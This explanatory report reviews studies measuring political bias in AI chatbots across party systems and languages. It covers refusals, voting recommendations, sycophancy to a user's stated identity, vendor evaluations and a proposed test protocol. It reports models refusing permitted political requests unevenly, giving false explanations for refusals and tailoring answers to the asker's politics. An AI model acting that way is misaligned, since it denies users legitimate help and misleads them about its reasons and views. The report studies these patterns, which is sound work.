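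The Socialists received 23.6 percent of the recommendations, the left-wing alliance Sumar 16.1 percent, the conservative People's Party (PP) 15.7 percent, the far-right Vox 10.4 percent and the left-wing Podemos 7.5 percent. The questions stated no opinions, so these shares can't be compared with the results of a rule that matches opinions to parties. The PP's share fell furthest below its vote in the 2023 election, which was about 33 percent. The Socialists' share was also below their vote of almost 32 percent. Sumar and Podemos ran together in 2023 and won about 12 percent of the vote, but they received almost 24 percent of the recommendations.

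Ferran Lalueza, one of the researchers, saw a clear progressive bias in January and more recognition for the PP and Vox in November. Part of that change may have come from refusals alone. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports over 1,200 queries to five assistants in the first study, which is consistent with the 244 per assistant in November. If each assistant also received 244 queries in January, ChatGPT's recommendations fell from about 105 to 35, while Grok's rose from about 87 to 99. In November, ChatGPT named the Socialists about half the time and Grok about a fifth of the time.

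Even if both chatbots had done the same in January and had named one party per answer, the Socialists' share of their recommendations would have fallen from about 36 to 28 percent, because ChatGPT, which favoured the Socialists, now answered less often. Lalueza considers Grok's larger role significant but not the whole explanation.

### How a refusal can favour a party

Refusals can favor one party, even though they name none, if a chatbot refuses some parties' voters more often than others'. In a hypothetical group of 200 voters, 100 have views that match party A and 100 have views that match party B. The chatbot identifies the right party whenever it answers, but it refuses 10 percent of A's voters and 40 percent of B's. Party A gets 90 recommendations and party B gets 60, so A has 60 percent of the total, yet a researcher who left out the refusals would report perfect accuracy.

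In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused users who wanted fewer foreign workers more often than it refused most other users. A filter that reacts to sensitive subjects will affect parties that campaign on those subjects, even if nobody at the company intended it to. A politician's name can also trigger a refusal. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 American presidential election, reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict opinions of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. According to the study, models that answer may not be typical of all models, so excluding the others can distort a comparison.

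Refusals applied equally to every party may still hurt small parties more than large ones. A voter who gets no answer still knows the large parties from television and posters, but may never hear of a small one that fits better. This is a reason to let chatbots describe every party on the ballot when they decline to choose one. Some of the Spanish answers that made no recommendation did describe parties without favouring any. However, a bad recommendation can do more harm than a refusal, and the errors in Hungary, the Netherlands and Japan give companies good reason to be cautious.

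A chatbot can also guide a voter without directly recommending a party. In Spain, ChatGPT answered about 20 percent of the queries by listing several parties, arranged by the user's priorities. Cristina Aced, another of the researchers, told Catalan News that linking priorities to parties can still influence a decision. A company could therefore reduce direct recommendations and still leave much of its chatbot's influence in place.

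### Which governments models will criticise

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested refusals across countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026, its researchers sent ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI requests about ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish some criticism of those in power, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The requests for each place targeted a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

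The researchers used seven requests and repeated each five times. After technical failures, 13,524 answers remained. The models refused requests for a protest flyer or a satirical poem 14 percent of the time for the five freer places and 34 percent of the time for the restrictive ones. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the models were not applying a law to people who lived under it.

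Refusal rates differed widely between companies from the same country. Among three American models, Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the freer places and 30 percent for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent for the freer places and 59 percent for the restrictive ones. The report gives conflicting refusal rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, so their individual figures are less reliable.

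The explanations models gave for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, with the explanation that it did not produce such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations cannot show why a model refused.

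Concern for the user's safety could explain some of the refusals, since distributing a flyer against the Thai king is more dangerous than distributing one against the British king. Neither safety nor local law explains the refusals about Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, against an average of 7.5 percent for the other four free countries. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much text discusses it in terms of its dispute with China.

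When asked for an opinion, however, the models refused 41 percent of questions for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments and to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, usually because of the danger. A model can therefore give less favorable answers about a government and still refuse to help its critics.

Among the restrictive countries, Turkey is the most relevant to party competition because several parties contest its elections. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five. The researchers did not ask for flyers against opposition leaders, so it is unclear whether Claude's refusals favour the government or whether it would refuse requests against either side equally often.

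### American and Chinese models in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared two American models, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They inserted each issue into 100 writing requests, such as requests for a letter or a report outline, with three framings and in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 requests per model.

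As in the Swedish study, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled how far each text supported or criticised the issue, after the researchers had tested it against 500 human-labelled texts. The table shows the percentage of mostly or entirely supportive texts minus the percentage of mostly or entirely critical ones, so a negative figure means critical texts were more common.

| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
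|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On issues about China, the language mattered more than the developer. In English, neutral texts were the most common, but all four models, including the Chinese ones, wrote more critical texts than supportive ones. Switching to Chinese made their texts 17 to 43 points more favourable. The two Chinese models were on average about 9 points more favourable than the American ones in English and about 24 points more favourable in Chinese. On issues about the United States, the developer mattered more. In Chinese, the Chinese models became more critical and the American models slightly more supportive.

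Lim and Röttger write that Chinese prompts generally favour China and disfavour the United States. Their overall figures for the American models do not show the effect against the United States, although it may hold for particular issues such as American policy on Taiwan. Support for an issue is also not always support for the country, since the American set of issues includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

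Tests of how models rate leaders gave similar results. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues asked eight models from the United States, China and France 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The models generally favoured democratic leaders, but they rated authoritarian ones significantly higher in Mandarin than in English. Most also agreed more with authoritarian statements in Mandarin. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people most need strict discipline and determination rose from 2.67 in English to 4 in Mandarin. Refusals did not depend systematically on the kind of government, as was also the case with the Oversight Board's opinion questions.

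These results seem to conflict with the small differences that Weeber and colleagues found between European languages, probably in large part because the subjects differed. German and Spanish newspapers describe environmental policy in similar terms, but Chinese and English texts about Taiwan or Xi Jinping differ greatly. Labat and colleagues also found that language changed consistent models' answers only on certain questions. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages on a general political questionnaire and found that language was one of the largest influences on their scores, particularly on economic issues. Only 18 questions determined the economic score, so a few changed answers could change it a lot.

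### Why comparing developers does not identify the cause

A difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4o Mini could come from any stage of their development. DeepSeek's pretraining data may have included a larger share of Chinese text, its tuning examples may have followed Chinese political rules, or both. The models' answers can't show which explanation is right, because they would be the same in each case. A company's country is also only a rough guide to these differences, since Grok differed from the other American models in Sweden.

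Comparing two languages within one model rules out differences between companies, since the weights are the same, but it does not show which training stage caused a difference between the languages. A model learns from different Chinese and English texts in pretraining, and it may also see different examples in the two languages during tuning. GPT-4o Mini writes more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, which could come from state media on the web, from Chinese-speaking raters or from examples that other models wrote. The Oversight Board lists training data, tuning and deliberate restrictions as possible causes of its results and does not choose between them.

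Two experiments show that changing either pretraining or tuning can shift a model's politics. Waight and colleagues added Chinese state media to pretraining, and the resulting shift remained after ordinary tuning. Weeber and colleagues left pretraining unchanged and shifted two models' politics using tuning examples. Neither experiment used the data or rules that companies apply to their chatbots.

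To test whether pretraining or tuning is the main cause of the difference between American and Chinese models' answers, researchers could take a base model from each country and tune separate copies on two sets of examples, one from an American company and one from a Chinese company. Pretraining would be the main cause if the four resulting models' answers depended more on the base model than on the examples. Open base models are already available, but companies rarely publish their tuning data.

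Refusal rules outside the model need a separate test. The Board's researchers used the models through cloud services with the additional safety filters turned off, so the refusals they recorded probably came from the models themselves. Gemini's fixed reply in 2024 more likely came from a filter in Google's product. Asking the same model the same questions through the public chatbot and the developer interface would show how many refusals the product adds, if both used the same version and had the same web access.

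## How to measure political bias fairly in different party systems

Before looking for the cause of an asymmetry, researchers have to decide what would count as unbiased. They have used voting advice applications, legislative seats, polls, news coverage and a legal ban on rankings as baselines. The choice matters because the same answers can favour a party by one baseline and disfavour it by another.

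### Five baselines and where each misleads

Equal treatment means that every party on the ballot gets the same number of mentions or recommendations. The best argument for it is that a chatbot should not decide which parties matter. It works well for descriptions, since a chatbot can easily give each of eleven parties a paragraph. For recommendations, it rewards tiny parties that split. In a country with ten parties, one that split into four would raise its combined share of recommendations from 10 to 31 percent, even if no voter changed their mind. Under a compromise in German law, public bodies should treat parties equally but may scale what they provide to a party's importance.

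Vote or seat shares are a sensible baseline when the user states no opinion and asks for the main parties, because voters determine them and nobody at an AI company can adjust them. But they fail for new parties. Tisza had not stood in Hungary's previous parliamentary election, so a chatbot that never mentioned it in 2026 would have counted as fair by that baseline.

The median voter has half of the electorate on each side. On a single left–right scale, the median voter's position can defeat any other in a majority vote, so it is a reasonable target for a model's own policy answers. It is a poor guide when parties differ on several issues. Suppose 55 percent of voters want higher pensions and 55 percent want less immigration. A model that gave the median answer on both issues would agree most with a party that promised both, even if only 10 percent of voters wanted both.

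Of these baselines, only a published matching rule uses the individual voter's preferences. But its results depend on the parties' recorded positions, so an extremist party that gives moderate answers to the questionnaire will match moderate voters, whatever its leaders say at rallies. Different matching rules can also disagree, as the congruence formula and a directional rule did for the invented German voter.

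Equal accuracy requires a chatbot to find the right party equally often for every party's voters. *Polistemics* supports this kind of standard, arguing that information should serve all citizens reliably and that a high average can hide poor service to some of them. The standard can be too harsh when a tiny party agrees with a larger one on 29 of 30 statements, because a single mistake may send the tiny party's voters to the larger party, which would suit them almost as well. It can also be too lenient, because a chatbot that was right for only 40 percent of each party's voters would pass.

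The matching rule is the best starting point for judging voting advice based on a user's opinions, with equal accuracy as a check on who is affected by the errors. Vote shares and the median voter are better suited to other questions.

### One chatbot, several verdicts

In a hypothetical country with five parties, a survey records the opinions of 1,000 voters. A published rule identifies the best-matching party for each voter, and a chatbot recommends one party to each. The table lists the parties from the political left to the political right. The three difference columns show each party's share of the chatbot's recommendations minus each baseline, in percentage points.

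| Party | Votes | Best matches | Chatbot's advice | Against equal shares | Against votes | Against matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Union | 6% | 15% | 4% | −16 | −2 | −11 | 20% |
| Labour | 30% | 25% | 40% | +20 | +10 | +15 | 86% |
| Centre | 12% | 20% | 10% | −10 | −2 | −10 | 35% |
| Conservatives | 36% | 25% | 24% | +4 | −12 | −1 | 60% |
| Homeland | 16% | 15% | 22% | +2 | +6 | +7 | 93% |

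The chatbot favours the Conservatives by 4 points if every party should get a fifth of the advice, but disfavours them by 12 points if advice should be proportional to votes. Under the matching rule, it recommends them almost exactly as often as it should. It also finds the right party for Conservative voters about as often as it does for all voters, which is 60.5 percent of the time.

The median-voter baseline detects no problem. The rule matches 400 voters with parties to the left of the Centre and 400 with parties to its right, so the median voter matches the Centre. The chatbot sends 440 voters to the left and 460 to the right, so its median recommendation is also the Centre, even though it recommends the party half as often as it should.

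### Why accuracy and share of advice belong together

The accuracy column uses this definition for each party p:

accuracy for p = profiles matching p for which the model names p / all profiles matching p

The other figure to report is

share of advice for p = answers that name p / all answers

The Conservatives' share looks right because two errors nearly cancel. Of the 250 voters who match them, the chatbot names them for 150 and sends 80 of the other 100 to Homeland. Meanwhile, it sends the Conservatives 90 voters who match other parties, mostly the Centre. The party's difference against matches is therefore

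(90 wrongly gained − 100 wrongly lost) / 1,000 = −1 percentage point.

A researcher who reported only the share would miss 190 mistakes.

Accuracy alone is just as misleading. A program that always named Labour would have perfect accuracy for Labour's voters. In the example, the chatbot's accuracy for Homeland is 93 percent, but 80 of the 220 people it sends to Homeland match another party. The Hungarian and Dutch tests are hard to compare partly because the Hungarian counts were per-party accuracies and the Dutch headline figures were shares of advice.

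### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The two companies that have published detailed tests of their own chatbots use neither figure. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. The charged prompts about the border with Mexico, for example, refer to racist militarisation and to an invasion.

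Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

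OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased without exceeding the estimate. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect the kind of errors the retrieval explanation predicts. OpenAI started with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but gives no figures.

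Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as for an essay defending Republican health policy and an essay defending the Democrats'. The 1,350 pairs cover nine types of task on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66.

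The Claude models received Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, but GPT-5 and Gemini received no such instructions. Anthropic has found that instructions can change the result noticeably, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect this difference.

Because a Claude model might be biased when grading Claude, Anthropic repeated some of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement doesn't prove that a grader is right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

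Anthropic and OpenAI have not extended the tests to other party systems in their later results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that questions about the American midterms triggered a web search 92 and 95 percent of the time. These search rates are useful, but rates for Hungary or Japan would be more so. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, still uses the 1,350 pairs. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, refers back to the 2025 test and adds no results for other countries.

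### From two sides to eleven parties

The eleven parties on Japan's list ballot form 55 pairs. Applying Anthropic's method to every pair would increase the number of comparisons from 1,350 to 74,250. The model would have to write only 14,850 answers, one for each party on each task and topic. That is manageable, but interpreting the average would be harder.

Suppose a model treats ten parties identically but always writes a worse essay for an eleventh. Only the ten pairs that include the eleventh party are uneven, so the model treats 45 of the 55 pairs evenly and scores 82 percent. In a two-party system, a model that always wrote a worse essay for one party would score zero. A multiparty version should therefore report a score for every party and highlight the lowest.

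On many topics, parties also don't split into two sides. In Japan, the far-right Sanseito and the Communists both wanted to ban corporate donations. A "left" and a "right" prompt on this issue would imply a disagreement that these parties don't have. Researchers could ask a model for the best case for each recorded position, then separately for the best case each party could make for the position it holds. If the Communists' case for the ban came out stronger than Sanseito's, the party's name would be the likely reason.

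A newer test applies the paired method outside the United States, but it compares countries instead of parties. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open models to analyse invented violations of international law and swapped the aggressor and the victim. Half of the 32 pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, and the other half were controls, some with fictional countries. A judge scored each pair of answers from 0 for equal treatment to 15 for very unequal treatment. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

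Tests of party bias most need to copy the controls used by Abboud and colleagues. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so they also measured the effect of rewording only the opening sentence. That alone produced substantial differences, and swapping the countries added about 1.24 points. Researchers on party bias could use fictional parties with real programmes in the same way. They could also judge every pair of answers twice, in a different order each time, as Abboud and colleagues did.

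### Wording, order and missing answers

The results of a political test can depend on its topics, its wording and the country where the test takes place, according to the earlier studies reviewed in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The Political Compass Test has a simpler flaw. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, 36 of its 62 statements express right-wing views and 20 express left-wing ones. A program that agreed with everything would score

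(36 − 20) / 62 = 0.26

on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The test therefore understates a left lean in models that tend to agree. Option order can have a similar effect, and researchers can remove it by shuffling the parties in every prompt.

Dropping refusals and unreadable answers can distort a result more, depending on how many there are. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded 6.8 percent of the answers in the first stage of their experiment. If 60 percent of a model's remaining answers were closer to the Democrats, the share among all answers would be between 56 and 63 percent. Gemini answered only 21 percent of the requests before the 2024 European election. If 60 percent of those answers had favoured one side, the share across all requests could have been anywhere from 13 to 92 percent. Reporting these limits takes little work and shows whether the missing answers matter.

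Abboud and colleagues count it as unequal treatment when a model refuses to analyse a scenario for one country but not for the other, and they separately report results without such pairs. The equivalent for voting advice is to keep refusals in both denominators and report the number of refusals for each party's voters.

### Answers for the person who seems to be asking

Survey respondents sometimes adapt their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do the same by varying one sentence before each question, in which the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican or neither. They collected 30,990 answers from six leading models.

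With no identity specified, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic survey respondents on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions. This share rose to 85–93 percent with the progressive Democrat identity and fell to 14–43 percent with the conservative Republican identity. By the researchers' measure of distance, answers shifted about eight times as far to the right with the Republican identity as they shifted to the left with the Democratic one.

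They suggest that the models already expect a left-leaning asker. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of their answers. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the Democratic option 75 percent of the time if the asker gave no identity, 87 percent if the asker was the progressive Democrat and 19 percent if the asker was the conservative Republican.

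This is good evidence that a single questionnaire doesn't show how a model will answer everyone. It is weaker evidence that the models lean left because they guess that an academic is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" and a retiree filling in a postal survey. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance from Democratic answers, the retiree and the ordinary American moved the models by only about 0.03 and the student hardly at all, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they took the user for an academic, the retiree should have made more difference. They seem to give roughly the same left-leaning answers to anyone who doesn't claim to be conservative.

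The researchers also found that models starting further left moved further right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.98. Some of the correlation may also arise because models that start further left have more room to move right.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested only American identities. In a multiparty system, researchers would need askers who identify with each party and several who identify with none. Unlike questionnaires, voting advice also requires distinguishing between information that should change the recommendation, such as a user's opinions on taxes, and information that should not, such as a user's statement that they are a researcher.

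### Real accounts

Most audits send questions through a developer interface, where the model knows nothing about the user, but a chatbot may remember a regular user's past conversations. Some studies imitate such users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) gave ChatGPT two political personas and a neutral one and varied its memory and custom instructions. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok.

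Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts. In the last four days before the American midterms, its 160 participants in five states installed a browser extension that sent each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican).

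ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers estimated the effect of memory by taking the average difference between answers with and without memory and subtracting the average difference between answers in the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score 1 and 0 and the two without it score 0 and −1. The average difference is 1 point both between settings and within each setting, so the estimated effect is zero. In the real data, the estimated effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

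Memory can change the rating of a single answer by much more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and, with memory on, an answer rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. These results are preliminary, and turning memory off does not make an account anonymous, because ChatGPT may still have access to the user's name and approximate location.

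Repeating the audit in a country with eleven parties would require more people. With 160 participants, each party would have fewer than 15 supporters on average, and the smallest might have none.

### Models that change during the study

A finding about a chatbot can be out of date before the next election, as the sharp fall in ChatGPT's party recommendations in Spain showed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore calls for systems that repeatedly ask models about many topics, across countries and languages, and keep the answers, though it acknowledges that this is costly. In one such project, described in MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, researchers put more than 12,000 prompts about the American presidential election to 12 models nearly every day from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million answers.

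Repeated tests are comparable only if the test stays the same. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that earlier models' scores differ from those in past cards because of routine updates to the evaluation. A small rise from one card to the next can therefore come from changes to the test, unless Anthropic scored both models with the same version. It used the same version for Mythos 5.1, which scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without standing instructions, and its predecessor Mythos 5, which scored 94.9 percent.

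### Qualities beyond accuracy

A chatbot can report a party's position correctly and still mislead voters through its tone or confidence. *Polistemics* tests this with the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties before the 2025 elections, and gave the models a passage with the party's reasons.

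Three smaller models then judged the answers with yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, impartiality and calibration. A faithful answer represents the passage without adding to it or distorting it. An impartial answer doesn't praise or criticise the party, or sharpen or soften the party's language. A calibrated answer is only as certain as the passage allows.

In other versions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, or added a contradictory one. The three models' average German score was 97 percent with the clear passage, 86 percent with none, 85 percent with a vague one and 80 percent with a contradiction. Placing the clear passage among irrelevant ones made almost no difference. The models therefore scored lower when the evidence was incomplete, as it often is when a chatbot looks up a new party.

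When the models were given a clear passage, scores for all German parties were between 94 and 99 percent. Without a passage, Qwen's score for Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties. Qwen scored lower there because it was more likely to answer from memory about Die Linke, which *Polistemics* counts as a fault even when the answer is right. Of the answers given from memory without a passage, 79 percent of Qwen's and 93 percent of Claude's matched the party's real position. GPT never answered from memory.

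The penalty is defensible, because a model that answers from memory will keep repeating a position after the party has dropped it. But many voters would prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer. The penalty also means that a party can score low even when the model has accurate information about it, so the benchmark can't replace a test of accuracy.

For two newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models typically merged contradictory passages into one position instead of pointing out the conflict. The researchers suggest that a model with little knowledge of a party may fail to detect the conflict. The evidence for BSW is limited because the party had given reasons for only 17 of its 38 answers.

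Models also toned down party language, especially that of the AfD and Die Linke. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" improved the AfD's score on this measure most, which suggests that its name had contributed to the softening. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because no human checked the judges' verdicts. The judges also compared the answers with passages that another model had rewritten in longer and more intense language than the parties' own, so some of the softening may have brought the text closer to the original.

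### A protocol that changes one thing at a time

A better test would include every party on the ballot and take their positions from a voting advice application before any model answers. It would also need about 100 voter profiles per party, preferably from real survey respondents. At an accuracy near 50 percent, 100 profiles give a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 31 points for the ten answers per combination in the Hungarian test.

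In the reference condition, a tuned model gets the voter's opinions but no web access, party list or party positions. Every other condition differs from a stated comparison in one respect:

| Condition | Compared with | What a change in accuracy or share would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Live web search | Reference | Current pages supply missing facts or introduce a slant |
| Fixed pages, equal in number and length for each party | Live web search | The choice of pages matters |
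| Same base model, tuned without political examples | Reference | Alignment tuning matters |
| Names of all parties on the ballot | Reference | The model had an incomplete or outdated party list |
| Names and positions | Names only | The model lacked or misremembered the positions |
| Positions under labels such as "Party A" | Names and positions | The party's reputation affects the advice |

If the prompt gives the parties' positions but not their names, any remaining errors must come from how the model compares parties with voters, or from the order and wording of the prompt. Shuffling the parties and using several phrasings would make order and wording a less likely cause.

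Only an open model lets researchers measure the effect of political documents in the tuning data. With OLMo 3, for example, they could remove those documents from the published data, tune the same base model again, and compare the two versions. Comparing a commercial chatbot with its developer interface would show only the effect of the product's rules and tools.

Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only when two things change together. A model won't search for a party whose name it never learned, so live search might help a new party only when the prompt also lists the party names. Adding a condition with both search and names would test this. Eleven parties, 100 profiles, eight conditions and four phrasings make 35,200 answers per model, slightly fewer than in the whole Japanese experiment.

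For each condition, researchers should report accuracy, share of recommendations and refusals for each party. They should also report how much worse the recommended party fits than the best match, so that a near-tie counts less than a bad mismatch. They could then use a smaller set of profiles to vary the asker's stated party and include volunteers' own accounts.

Each new round of testing should also include the same open model, with the same weights and no web access. If its results change, the test has changed, and researchers can correct for that before concluding that a newer chatbot has become fairer.
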